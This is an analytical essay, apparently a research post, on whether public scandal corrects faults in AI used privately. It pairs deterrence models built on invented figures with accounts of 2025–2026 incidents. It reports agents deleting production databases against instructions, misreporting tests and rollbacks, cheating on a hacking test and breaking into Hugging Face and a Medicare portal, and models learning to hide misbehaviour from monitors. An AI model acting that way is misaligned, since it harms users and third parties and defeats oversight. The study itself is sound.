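Suppose a coding agent sometimes reports that it has tested its work when it has skipped some of the tests. It finishes sooner and costs less to run, so customers who don't notice prefer it to a more careful rival. Let g be the extra use this shortcut brings the model in each generation, where a generation is one round of training and releasing models. Let L be the use the model loses if the public finds out, and let p be the chance of exposure. The shortcut's expected net advantage is

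g − pL

The trait spreads if this number is positive and declines if it is negative, so selection changes sign at p = g/L. If the shortcut increases a model's use by 5% and exposure cuts its use by half, the threshold is 0.05/0.5, or 0.1. The shortcut then declines only if the public has more than a one in ten chance of discovering it in each generation.

This reasoning comes from the economics of deterrence, particularly Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted 1974). Becker assumed that people commit an offense if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. For someone indifferent to risk, doubling the punishment offsets halving the chance of conviction. People who dislike risk respond more to the size of the punishment, while people who enjoy risk respond more to the chance of conviction.

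Selection can produce the same result without anyone making a deliberate calculation. The developer may not know that its agent skips tests, and may simply release whichever candidate version gets better ratings.

### Ten generations

With invented pass rates, the filters that Mengesha and colleagues describe gave a chance of exposure of about 0.19 for public chat and 0.01 for background agents. The table adds three values between these. In each row, 10% of models start with the trait, and each generation multiplies the ratio of models with the trait to models without it by 1 + g − pL.

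| Chance of exposure | Change per generation | Share after ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 (public chat) | −4.7% | 6% |
| 0.15 | −2.5% | 8% |
| 0.10 (threshold) | 0 | 10% |
| 0.05 | +2.5% | 12% |
| 0.01 | +4.5% | 15% |

When the chance of exposure falls from 0.19 to 0.15, the trait still declines, but at about half the speed. Below 0.1, selection reverses, and the models that take the shortcut gain on those that don't.

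Even reversed selection is slow at these rates. A trait that gains 4.5% a generation needs about 50 generations to spread from a tenth of models to half. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) puts one generation, a cycle of training and deployment, at roughly three months to a year, so 50 generations would take roughly 12 to 50 years. A sudden deterioration in private AI systems would need another cause, such as a change in how developers train them.

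### Lost customers and retrained models

So far, a trait has declined only because models that have it lose users to models that don't. But developers often respond to a scandal by changing the model and keeping its users, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price derived around 1970, separates these two kinds of change. In the notation of Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, slightly simplified, it reads

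Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is the trait, which can be 1 for a model that takes the shortcut and 0 for one that doesn't. The average, z̄, is then the share of models that take the shortcut, weighted by use. A model's fitness, w, is how fast its use grows compared with the average. Cov is covariance, E is the average, and Δ is the change from one generation to the next.

In words, the change in the average trait equals the covariance of fitness and trait, plus the fitness-weighted average change from each model to its successor. Gardner calls the two parts selection and transmission. He stresses that the equation follows from definitions, so it can't predict the outcome of any particular case. The equation is useful here because a scandal can act through both parts, and "scandal-based selection", as used here, includes both.

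In public chat, lost use lowers the trait's share from 10% to about 9.6% in the first generation. If developers also retrain half of the models that the public catches to remove the trait, the share falls by another half a percentage point, to 9.0%. The same policy has little effect on background agents because the public catches so few of them. Among these agents, lost and gained use together raise the trait's share by 0.40 percentage points and retraining lowers it by only 0.03, so the trait still spreads.

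### Could a larger penalty make up for it?

Becker's theory suggests punishing the rare exposed failure more heavily. If the chance of exposure is 0.01, L would have to be ten times as large, or 500% of the model's use, to stop the trait from spreading. But a model can't lose more than all its use, and even if every exposure ended the model, the shortcut would still gain 4% a generation on average. The rest of the penalty would have to come from elsewhere, such as fines, damages or customers leaving the company's other products.

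This calculation probably understates the effect of rare disasters, because growth compounds. A business that grows by 50% one year and shrinks by 50% the next has an average growth rate of zero but ends up a quarter smaller. Lo and Zhao apply this point to AI. Copies of a model share the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and often the same infrastructure, so one failure can hit all of them at once. In that case, the type with the highest expected logarithm of growth wins in the long run, even if another type has higher average growth.

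If exposure affects every copy at once, the threshold in the example falls from 0.1 to about 0.075, because compounding makes severe losses matter more, much as risk aversion does for Becker's offenders. But the background agents' shortcut still grows by about 4% a generation, and exposure would have to eliminate more than 99% of the model's use to stop it.

The size of L is unclear. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents and companies' disclosures about the risks, could not measure how much the companies lost from the incidents. L may also differ between settings, since business customers may not punish the faults that the public would.

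People must also be able to see good behavior to reward it. Tyler Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution that Hendrycks's work lacked a formal account of human choices, and Lo and Zhao's model comes close to providing one. In the model, each copy of an AI either provides a service to humans, which reduces its own replication, or uses all its resources to replicate. Occasionally, a shared failure strikes a whole family of copies, and people decide which copies to restore.

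If people restore copies regardless of how the copies behaved, helpful behavior never survives in this model. Helpful AIs may leave people richer and better able to maintain AI systems, but selfish AIs benefit just as much. For helpfulness to survive, people have to favor helpful copies and identify them accurately. Suppose failures occur in 2% of generations, helping uses 10% of a copy's resources, and copies can't restore themselves. By Lo and Zhao's formula, people would have to restore helpful copies more than about 86% of the time, and selfish ones less than 14%, before selection favored any helpfulness.

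This is a theoretical model without data on actual AI systems, so I would not put much weight on the 86% figure. The qualitative point still seems right.

 If customers can't tell which agents skip tests, they can't reward the ones that don't.

### Selection for concealment

Two traits can do equal harm and still differ in how often people notice them. For example, two kinds of model might invent sources equally often, one with titles so absurd that readers laugh and post them, the other with titles that sound plausible. Public pressure would fall mostly on the first kind, even if neither model intends to deceive.

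Suppose that in public chat 5% of models have the visible fault, which has a 0.19 chance of exposure, and another 5% have the hidden fault, which has a 0.01 chance. Either fault increases a model's use by 5%, but the model loses half its use if the public finds out. After ten generations, the visible fault has fallen to about 3% of models and the hidden fault has risen to nearly 8%. There are about a third fewer scandals, but the total share of faulty models has risen slightly, from 10% to 10.8%. Someone who judged progress by the number of scandals would conclude that the models had improved.

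Training can have a similar effect within a single model. Lo and Zhao recount experiments published in 2025, which found that penalizing visible signs of misbehavior can teach a model to hide it. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) compare this to what criminologists call restrictive deterrence, in which offenders respond to punishment by changing how they offend rather than stopping. They offer it only as an analogy, since nobody has shown that the two have the same cause.

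Heavier penalties can make concealment worse. Lo and Zhao find that when people judge AI behavior imperfectly, genuine compliance prevails only if penalties are strong enough to discourage bad behavior but not so strong that faking compliance or evading control is more advantageous. A small extension of the invented example gives the same pattern. Suppose outsiders wrongly blame a faultless model 6% of the time, and hiding the shortcut takes extra work that slows a model and reduces its use by 8%. The table gives the expected change in use per generation.

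| Loss from exposure | No shortcut | Visible shortcut | Hidden shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.2% | +1.1% | −3.2% |
| 50% | −3.0% | −4.7% | −3.5% |
| 80% | −4.8% | −10.6% | −3.8% |

The visible shortcut does best when the penalty is light, the faultless model when it is moderate, and the hidden shortcut when it is heavy. Under the heavy penalty, false accusations reduce the faultless model's use by 4.8%, while the hidden shortcut loses only 3.8% on balance because its 5% gain offsets most of what it loses by hiding. Without false accusations, the faultless model would do best under both the moderate and heavy penalties, so accurate attribution matters for protecting faultless models as well as for catching guilty ones.

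### When one model serves both settings

A developer often sells the same base model for both chat and background agents, although the comparison between them assumes that each has its own models. A public scandal can therefore lead to a correction that business customers also receive, even if none of them complained.

If the same model serves both settings, its chance of exposure is the average of the chances in each, weighted by use. With the figures above, that average falls to the threshold of 0.1 when about 51% of use is private. Until private use reaches that share, pressure from the chat audience is enough to protect business customers too. Beyond it, the gains in private use outweigh the losses in chat, and the trait spreads in both settings.

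The 51% depends on the example's assumed numbers and is not a forecast. If chat users reported a fifth of the failures they recognized, instead of three-tenths, the sign would flip at about 25% private use. If the shortcut gained the model only 2%, it would flip at about 84%. Still, the example suggests that a developer can move much of its business into private use before public pressure stops working, provided that both settings share the model and the fault.

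Public and private uses of the same model often won't share a fault. A chat user who asks for a recipe can't discover that the model skips software tests on a six-hour job. If a trait appears only in long agent tasks, the chance of exposure stays near 0.01 however many people use the chatbot. This seems to me the most serious weakness of the shared-model argument, because private use is also growing in those long tasks.

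Developers may also tune a separate version for business customers. OpenAI did the reverse when it gave ChatGPT its own version of GPT-4o. A public correction reaches a separate business version only if the developer carries it over. In the invented example, the developer would have to carry over a little under half of its public corrections to keep the shortcut from spreading among business models.

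Even when a chatbot and an API use the same model weights, a correction may exist only in the software around the model. Lemieux and Abouzeid studied 18 incidents from 2026 and found that developers had run some cybersecurity evaluations without the safeguards they used in their products. They also cite a hundredfold reduction in misbehavior under the production setup. If a developer responds to a scandal by adding a filter to its chatbot, a customer who uses the model through the API may still get the old behavior.

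### Repeated failures and private discoveries

Two further assumptions make the outlook for private use too gloomy. One is that the trait gets only one chance of exposure per generation. A real fault may occur thousands of times, and if each occurrence had an independent 1% chance of becoming public, 11 occurrences would raise the overall chance of exposure above the 0.1 threshold.

Disclosures of repeated failures are unlikely to be independent. If a company has no reason to publish the first failure, it probably has no reason to publish the eleventh. One exposed error among thousands may also look like a fluke and reduce the model's use by far less than half. Repetition helps most when the failures are spread over many customers who can share what they find.

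Developers sometimes act without public pressure, contrary to the other assumption, that only the public can make them act. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes providers running automated classifiers on their systems' inputs and outputs, which can flag harmful content that no outsider reports. Developers also catch problems during training. Lemieux and Abouzeid mention that a bug had trained an early version of an Anthropic model on misbehavior it should have reported, and that the team restarted the training.

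Private discovery could make a large difference. In the background-agent example, the trait would lose its whole advantage if the developer had a little over a 4% chance per generation of finding the shortcut and removing it. That should be easy for a company with good monitoring to achieve, and much easier than the tenfold increase in penalties that public exposure would need to have the same effect.

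But the developer has to find the shortcut, which a search for misuse would probably miss, and want to remove it. When a fault annoys paying customers, the developer would probably fix it without a scandal. A shortcut with a positive g, however, brings in business for as long as nobody notices it. OpenAI released its GPT-4o update despite some private warning that it was off, because users seemed to like it.

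## How did failures of AI agents inside companies become public?

Several failures of AI tools in ordinary business use, not counting the AI laboratories' own agents, became public between July 2025 and April 2026, although outsiders could not watch the tools at work. In each case, someone harmed by the failure was free to describe it, employees leaked it, or the AI's output appeared in a document that outsiders could read. Exposure took between ten minutes and about two months. Most of the corrections that companies then described were to the software around the model or to their own working practices, rather than to the model itself.

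### Customers who posted the evidence

Replit sells an AI agent that builds software from a user's instructions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was testing it in a 12-day experiment when it deleted his production database, which held live data. It did so despite a code freeze he had declared, a period in which nothing should change. On July 18 he posted about the deletion on X. According to SFist (2025), his screenshots showed messages in which the agent called its action a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and acknowledged ignoring an instruction to show him every change first.

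Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on X on July 20. In the reply, which NDTV reproduced, he began with "We saw Jason's post" and said the company had worked over the weekend to start separating customers' development and production databases automatically. He also promised a refund and a postmortem. Fortune (2025) added that Replit was improving its rollback system, which restores earlier versions, and building a planning-only mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them. This case gives the clearest evidence here that publicity produced a correction, because the company's announcement began by mentioning the customer's post.

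The agent had told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, and his first posts made the data loss seem permanent. He later recovered the data by hand.

PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses, had a similar failure nine months later, on April 24, 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, described it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It ran into a problem with a login credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also allowed deletions.

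A single nine-second request deleted the production database and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive in a public post within ten minutes of the deletion. He published his full account the next day and asked reporters to contact him. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway had recovered the data by April 27. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab announced for Railway that customers now had 48 hours to undo any deletion made through its API. Railway's website already offered that protection, but its API had carried out deletions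 immediately.

Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access, while Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens existed but that Railway's setup process didn't make the right choice obvious. They agree on the more important points, which are the command the agent sent and Railway's failure to ask for confirmation.

The Replit and PocketOS stories both spread with an apparent confession by the agent. In a round-up of agent failures, ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, repeated the PocketOS confession as the agent's explanation of what it had done. But a model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the cause. The command that Crane published and the logs that Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have are much better evidence, because they record what the agent did.

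Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, also made public a failure that affected her. In February 2026 she posted that an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source platform, had deleted emails from her inbox without permission after she asked it to sort through them. The admission is awkward for someone in her job, but she knew exactly what was missing and could decide for herself whether to tell anyone. It is less clear who would bear the consequences of the failure, since an open-source project has no subscribers to lose.

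### Employees who talked to journalists

In mid-December 2025, a tool that customers of Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), use to track their spending stopped working for 13 hours. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cited four people familiar with the matter as saying that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon had written an internal postmortem but, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, never shared it publicly. The story came out about two months after the outage, and on February 20, 2026, Reuters reported that Amazon had confirmed the outage.

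Amazon publicly disputed the cause. It blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. The outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon also called the newspaper's report of a second AWS outage entirely false. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere within Amazon.

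Amazon's explanation and the employees' account can both be true. The faulty permissions explain why Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it did. An engineer with the same permissions could have made the same mistake, so it is useful to compare how often agents and engineers make such mistakes. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but outsiders can't check this claim without Amazon's records.

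The leak probably didn't cause the main correction. Amazon told the newspaper that it had introduced staff training and mandatory peer review after the December incident, and in its public reply it credited its usual process for learning from errors. Private correction therefore seems to have worked at Amazon. But Amazon also sells Kiro to other businesses, which had no way to learn from the incident until employees talked. The absence of customer inquiries suggests that the outage was minor and that customers would never have exposed it.

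Amazon faced a second round of reports in March 2026, this time about its shopping site. According to Fortune (2026), more than 22,000 users reported problems on an outage tracker, and customers couldn't check out or see prices. Amazon blamed "a software code deployment". The Financial Times then obtained internal briefs and emails that described a "trend of incidents" and listed AI-assisted changes among the causes. A later Fortune article (2026) cited CNBC's finding that the reference to AI had disappeared from the document before the meeting where staff were to discuss it.

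Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool and that AI-written code caused none of them. In that incident, it said, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon described the cause as unrelated to AI. The outdated wiki and the engineer's trust in the advice clearly contributed, but the tool's role is hard to reconcile with that description. Amazon also pointed out that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims. It didn't identify which outage the AI tool had contributed to, so shoppers who couldn't check out that week still can't tell whether AI contributed.

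Journalists learned of an agent's failure at Meta within about a week. The Information first reported it in March 2026, after seeing internal messages and an incident report. An engineer had asked an in-house agent to analyze a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted a wrong answer to the forum without the engineer's approval. An employee followed it, which exposed company and user data to unauthorized staff for almost two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

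Meta confirmed the incident but said that nobody had mishandled user data. Its spokesperson told The Verge that the agent had only answered a question, and that an engineer who knew better or made other checks would have avoided the problem (*A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta*, 2026). An employee told The Information that other security issues had contributed, according to Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026).

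Amazon and Meta therefore both pointed to the person who used the AI or relied on it. They had grounds for this, since people did skip checks that could have prevented the damage. But if only the companies' own summaries had survived, outsiders might have read nothing beyond "user error". Public records can also misidentify the tool. The OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an entry that software generated from press coverage, refers to "Meta's OpenClaw", although Meta's spokesperson had described an internal agent similar to OpenClaw.

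Leaks of this kind are easier at large technology companies, where many employees can read an internal postmortem and national newspapers assign reporters to cover the company. Some staff may also have a grievance. The Financial Times found Amazon employees who doubted that AI tools were useful for most of their work, while the company was pressing for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. A small manufacturer whose agent made the same mistake would have fewer potential sources and probably no reporter assigned to cover it.

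### A report that outsiders could check

The Deloitte case involved a language model that helped write a document, not an agent acting on a live system, and its disclosure did not depend on a victim or a leak. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consulting firm about A$440,000 to review the department's automated system for penalising welfare recipients. The department published the 237-page report on its website in July 2025, according to Fortune (2025), or in August, according to *Deloitte will refund Australian government for AI hallucination-filled report*.

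Chris Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, read the report and found references to works that did not exist. Accounting Times reports that he noticed more than a dozen invented items attributed to his colleagues. The report also contained a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment. Rudge alerted the press, and the Australian Financial Review published the first story in late August, according to the news aggregator Briefly. The delay was therefore between a few weeks and nearly two months.

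Official confirmation that AI was involved took about another month. In early October the department quietly published a corrected version, whose methods section disclosed the use of GPT-4o. RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) quotes Rudge as saying that this disclosure turned a strong hypothesis into a confession. Until then, an outsider could prove that the references were false but not that a model had invented them.

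Newsday (2025) reported that Deloitte would refund part of its fee. Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations. OpenAI, which had developed the model, faced no visible penalty. According to the disclosure, the department had licensed the tool and hosted it in its own account on Microsoft's cloud, where Deloitte's staff used it, so several organizations stood between the model and the report's readers.

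In November, Fortune (2025) reported that another Deloitte report, for a government in Canada, contained invented research. Both reports were public, and false references are unusually easy to check because a reader can look for the source. A weak argument or a badly chosen assumption in either report would have been much harder to attribute to a model. If Deloitte had written the Australian report for a private client, its only readers might have been a few managers who wanted the conclusions and had no reason to check the footnotes.

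### Route, delay and consequence

The table gives the time from each failure to its first public report. For Deloitte, it starts from the report's publication.

| Case | How it became public | Delay | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | The customer's posts | Probably a day or two | Refund; separate development and production databases, better rollback, planning-only mode |
| Deloitte Australia, 2025 | An academic reader alerted the press | A few weeks to nearly two months | Partial refund; corrected report that disclosed the use of AI |
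| AWS and Kiro, December 2025 | Employees told a newspaper | About two months | Peer review and training, already in place when the story appeared |
| Yue's inbox, February 2026 | Her own post | Unclear, probably short | Press coverage |
| Amazon's shopping site, March 2026 | Shoppers saw outages; leaked documents mentioned AI | Probably under two weeks | New internal guidance |
| Meta, March 2026 | Internal messages and an incident report reached a journalist | About a week | Meta closed off the exposed data |
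| PocketOS, April 2026 | The founder's posts | Ten minutes; full account the next day | The hosting company recovered the data and made deletions reversible |

These delays can't be used to estimate how likely a failure is to become public, because they come only from failures that did. There could have been ten similar deletions for each one in the table, or a thousand. Crane listed several earlier complaints about Cursor, including one from a user who lost a dissertation and others on the company's own forum. These were also public, but they drew less attention than the complaint from a founder whose customers couldn't hand over rental cars. A systematic search of public posts might find many more.

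### Corrections outside the model

The most useful corrections in these cases would work with any model. An agent can't delete a production database it can't reach, and a Railway customer can reverse a deletion whichever agent made it. Crane argued for this kind of fix. He regarded written instructions not to run destructive commands as advice to the model, and wanted the systems that receive its commands to enforce the limits.

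But a company's correction protects only its own customers. Replit separated its development and production databases after an agent working in development had deleted live data. Nine months later, a different agent working in PocketOS's staging environment deleted live data hosted by another company. Kiro's deletion at AWS came between the two. Three cases are too few to show whether agents were becoming more or less likely to do this on a given task, and the models' developers may have trained against the behavior without announcing it. But a well-publicized failure at one company had not prevented similar failures at others.

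Crane's account also directed public anger away from the model. He blamed Cursor and Railway and left the question of the model's responsibility for a later article. That was reasonable, since he wanted his data back and Railway was the company that could recover it. As a result, Railway, the host, suffered the most visible consequences and changed most quickly, while Anthropic, which had trained the model, faced less direct pressure.

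Making deletions reversible may weaken that pressure further. If a customer can undo an agent's mistake in a minute, the mistake does little harm and hardly anyone will post about it. That is good for the customer, but the model still tends to delete things on a guess, which may do damage at a company that can't reverse deletions. Railway could offset this by counting the deletions that customers reverse and telling the developers of the agents responsible.

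### Failures with none of these routes

Lemkin and Crane could publish what happened because they ran their own companies, unlike most people who see an agent fail at work. So the first group of failures likely to stay hidden is those that harm only the organization using the AI, when its managers prefer to keep quiet and its staff don't know about them or don't talk.

Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to compare suppliers' bids, and the agent regularly misreads the delivery terms. The company sometimes picks the worse offer and pays a little too much. No outsider, including the losing suppliers, can see the comparison, and no journalist would care about it. An employee who spots an error corrects it. Nobody who knows about the fault has both the freedom and a reason to publicize it.

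The same applies when the harm falls on someone outside the company who sees only a decision. An insurer's internal tool might leave a relevant medical letter out of its summary of a claim. If the insurer then refuses the claim, the claimant can complain but has no way to know that a model left out the letter. The claims handler could compare the summary with the file, but may have stopped reading the files because the summaries are usually good.

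In nearly all of the exposed cases, something visibly stopped working or went missing soon after the AI acted. Reid and colleagues note that errors surface unusually quickly in software engineering. Agents struggle most in fields without an immediate check, such as law, where a qualified person has to assess the work, and long-term planning, where nobody can say for certain what the best plan was. Companies that use agents for this work will probably get more errors than programmers do but notice fewer of them. Most of their legal advice and planning is also confidential.

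## What did the 2026 incidents with the laboratories' own agents show?

Some of the biggest AI scandals of 2026 began in training runs and internal tests, out of sight of customers and the public, when AI agents got into other organizations' computer systems. One case led to a parliamentary hearing. These incidents are the strongest evidence against the view that AI in private use escapes public correction. But the victim noticed the intrusion in only one of the best-documented cases. In most of the others, the developer found it later in its own logs and then decided when to tell people.

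### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where AI developers share models and datasets. Over the weekend of July 11 and 12, OpenAI's AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. The agents were supposed to be taking a test of hacking skill, and many were trying to cheat on it. An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release caused most of the damage, so this was a highly private use of AI.

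Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with the public models and datasets, and it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. From more than 17,000 logged events, it could tell that an AI agent was responsible, but not whose agent it was. The company thought someone might have bypassed the safeguards of a commercial model or used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It did not mention the possibility that a developer's own test had gone wrong.

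Only OpenAI could finish identifying the source of the Hugging Face incident. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on July 19 flagged unusual activity in the company's own network. Staff traced it to the agents, connected it to Hugging Face on July 20, and told Hugging Face and the public on July 21.

OpenAI would probably have found the agents even if Hugging Face had kept quiet, because by July 19 the agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI might then have settled the matter privately with Hugging Face. After July 16, however, if OpenAI had stayed silent, it would have left law enforcement looking for an unknown attacker.

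Hugging Face nearly missed the attack. According to its later technical account, which Lemieux and Abouzeid cite, its security system pieced together the first signals but rated the alert too low to call in the staff on duty. When engineers then tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The engineers used an open-weight model on their own machines instead. A company with less expertise might never have learned that an AI agent had been inside its systems.

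OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, about six weeks before the intrusion, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and reaching the internet when it should have had no access. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant the agent's behavior was, and the tests resumed.

The public learned about these warnings from OpenAI's own report of August 26. Pressure for more detail had been growing since July (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details about how the Hugging Face*). METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that study AI risks, published a 91-page analysis the same day. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so the review period didn't include the late-May warnings.

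### The Medicare portal

Early on June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one government agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that the agent copied unpublished statistics and internal files. The statistics were totals with no personal information. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the access to June 18. It was still June 18 in California at the time.

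Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, apparently did not notice the breach. OpenAI found it on August 11 while reviewing what its models had done in training. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by August 12 but did not tell Services Australia until 29 days later, on September 10, when it emailed an address the agency keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

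Albanese made the breach public around September 24, about 14 weeks after it happened. By then OpenAI had known about it for six weeks, and the email had been in a government inbox for two weeks. The released messages show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. Governments can therefore have their own reasons to delay disclosure, even when they are the victims.

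The political reaction was strong for a breach that exposed no patient records. Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was extremely concerned. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney that the company should have done better. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) quotes OpenAI as admitting that its initial responses "fell short".

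The legal consequences have been slight. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties after Medicare*, a weak source because it is a reposted news story, police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. According to the same story, the breach was legal under current law and OpenAI was not expected to face a penalty. The government has since promised to make reporting compulsory. Until it does, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI do vládního*, companies can decide whether to disclose such incidents.

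### Anthropic's search and the partner's tests

OpenAI's announcement of July 21 prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs, according to a comparison of the summer's disclosures by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. In three incidents, the earliest from April, Claude models had entered the systems of real organizations. None of the three organizations had detected the activity. Anthropic notified them on July 27 and the public on July 30.

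In the most serious incident, a model published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, and the model then entered a security company's database. Irregular, an outside firm that ran the tests for Anthropic, had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet, although their instructions said they had no connection.

Other developers had similar incidents. According to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, OpenAI disclosed in early August that one of its models had broken into a real website during a test at Irregular. OpenAI made the disclosure alongside a report by the UK AI Security Institute on incidents in the institute's own tests. Models from Meta and Google were also involved in incidents during a partner's tests, and Google confirmed its incident after a press report.

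Anthropic's first search missed one of the four incidents, even though the company had full records of these tests and a strong motive to be thorough. A later review found the fourth, which Anthropic described on September 9.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20, after missed warnings from late May | July 16; source named July 21 | The victim |
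| Medicare portal | June 19 | August 11 or 12 | Around September 24 | The Australian prime minister |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | Between July 21 and 27 | July 30 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | Unclear | After the first scan | September 9 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's model at Irregular | Unclear | By August 4 | About August 4 | OpenAI |

Hugging Face is the only victim in the table known to have noticed an intrusion by itself, and its disclosure helped expose some of the other intrusions. OpenAI's announcement came after it and prompted a search by Anthropic, which found victims who had noticed nothing. One public scandal can therefore make other developers look for the same fault, provided they have kept the records. A simple model that gives each failure a separate chance of exposure leaves out this effect.

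### Changes to test environments

Most of the changes OpenAI described on August 26 concerned the environments where it trains and tests models. The July tests had run without the automated monitors that read a model's reasoning as it works. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in July, uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. The company estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

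OpenAI also began building more isolated test environments and tightened its rules for emergencies. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they must pause the activity.

The company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and alignment. In late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run, and it described the cost and delay to its research as significant. According to the Associated Press, it paused training of its latest models again in September. These pauses are among the clearest consequences any developer has faced for a failure in private use, but a pause doesn't by itself change how a model behaves.

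Notification became faster too. Kwon told the Australian committee that OpenAI now watches models live during tests, with an alarm that goes off if they use the internet in an unexpected way. He said this allowed the company to notify the government of New South Wales within 48 hours of another improper access, to a research database at the state's crime statistics office. That is much faster than the earlier 29 days, although the account comes from the company.

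The scandal probably doesn't explain all of this. OpenAI attributed its stronger safeguards both to the incident and to the capabilities of Astra, the model it was preparing to release, so it would have needed some of them even without the incident.

### Changes to the models

OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model that caused most of the damage, which presumably took it out of use. It also described new training for later models. One part rewards a model for stopping or asking for help when a task is broken or impossible. This matters because the July test included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Another part teaches models to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents.

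OpenAI wrote that it was already building many of these advances into its next generation of models. If the training works, it would complete the last two steps of scandal-based selection, but the August report gives no results for models trained this way.

The hundredfold drop in misbehavior that OpenAI measured under its production setup came from outside the model. A laboratory could extend that setup to its tests, record far fewer incidents, and still pass the trait behind them on to later models.

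In Anthropic's published re-creations of its incidents, Claude Mythos 5 acted harmfully in about 80% of runs and newer models did so in about 30%, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid. The drop might reflect pressure from the scandal or ordinary improvements in training, but 30% is still a high rate for behavior that had already reached real organizations.

Whether a developer changes its model depends partly on what it believes went wrong. On July 30, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment, partly because the models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward believing this. Under the first diagnosis, the main fix was better test environments, while the second gave Anthropic more reason to change its models. The public could not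 have made this correction because it depended on transcripts that Anthropic held.

GPT-6.1 Astra looks like the clearest case of selection against a model. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. The summer's scandals had involved much the same fault. OpenAI's own testers found it this time, so the company might have held the model back even without the scandals, but two months of public criticism probably made a release harder to justify.

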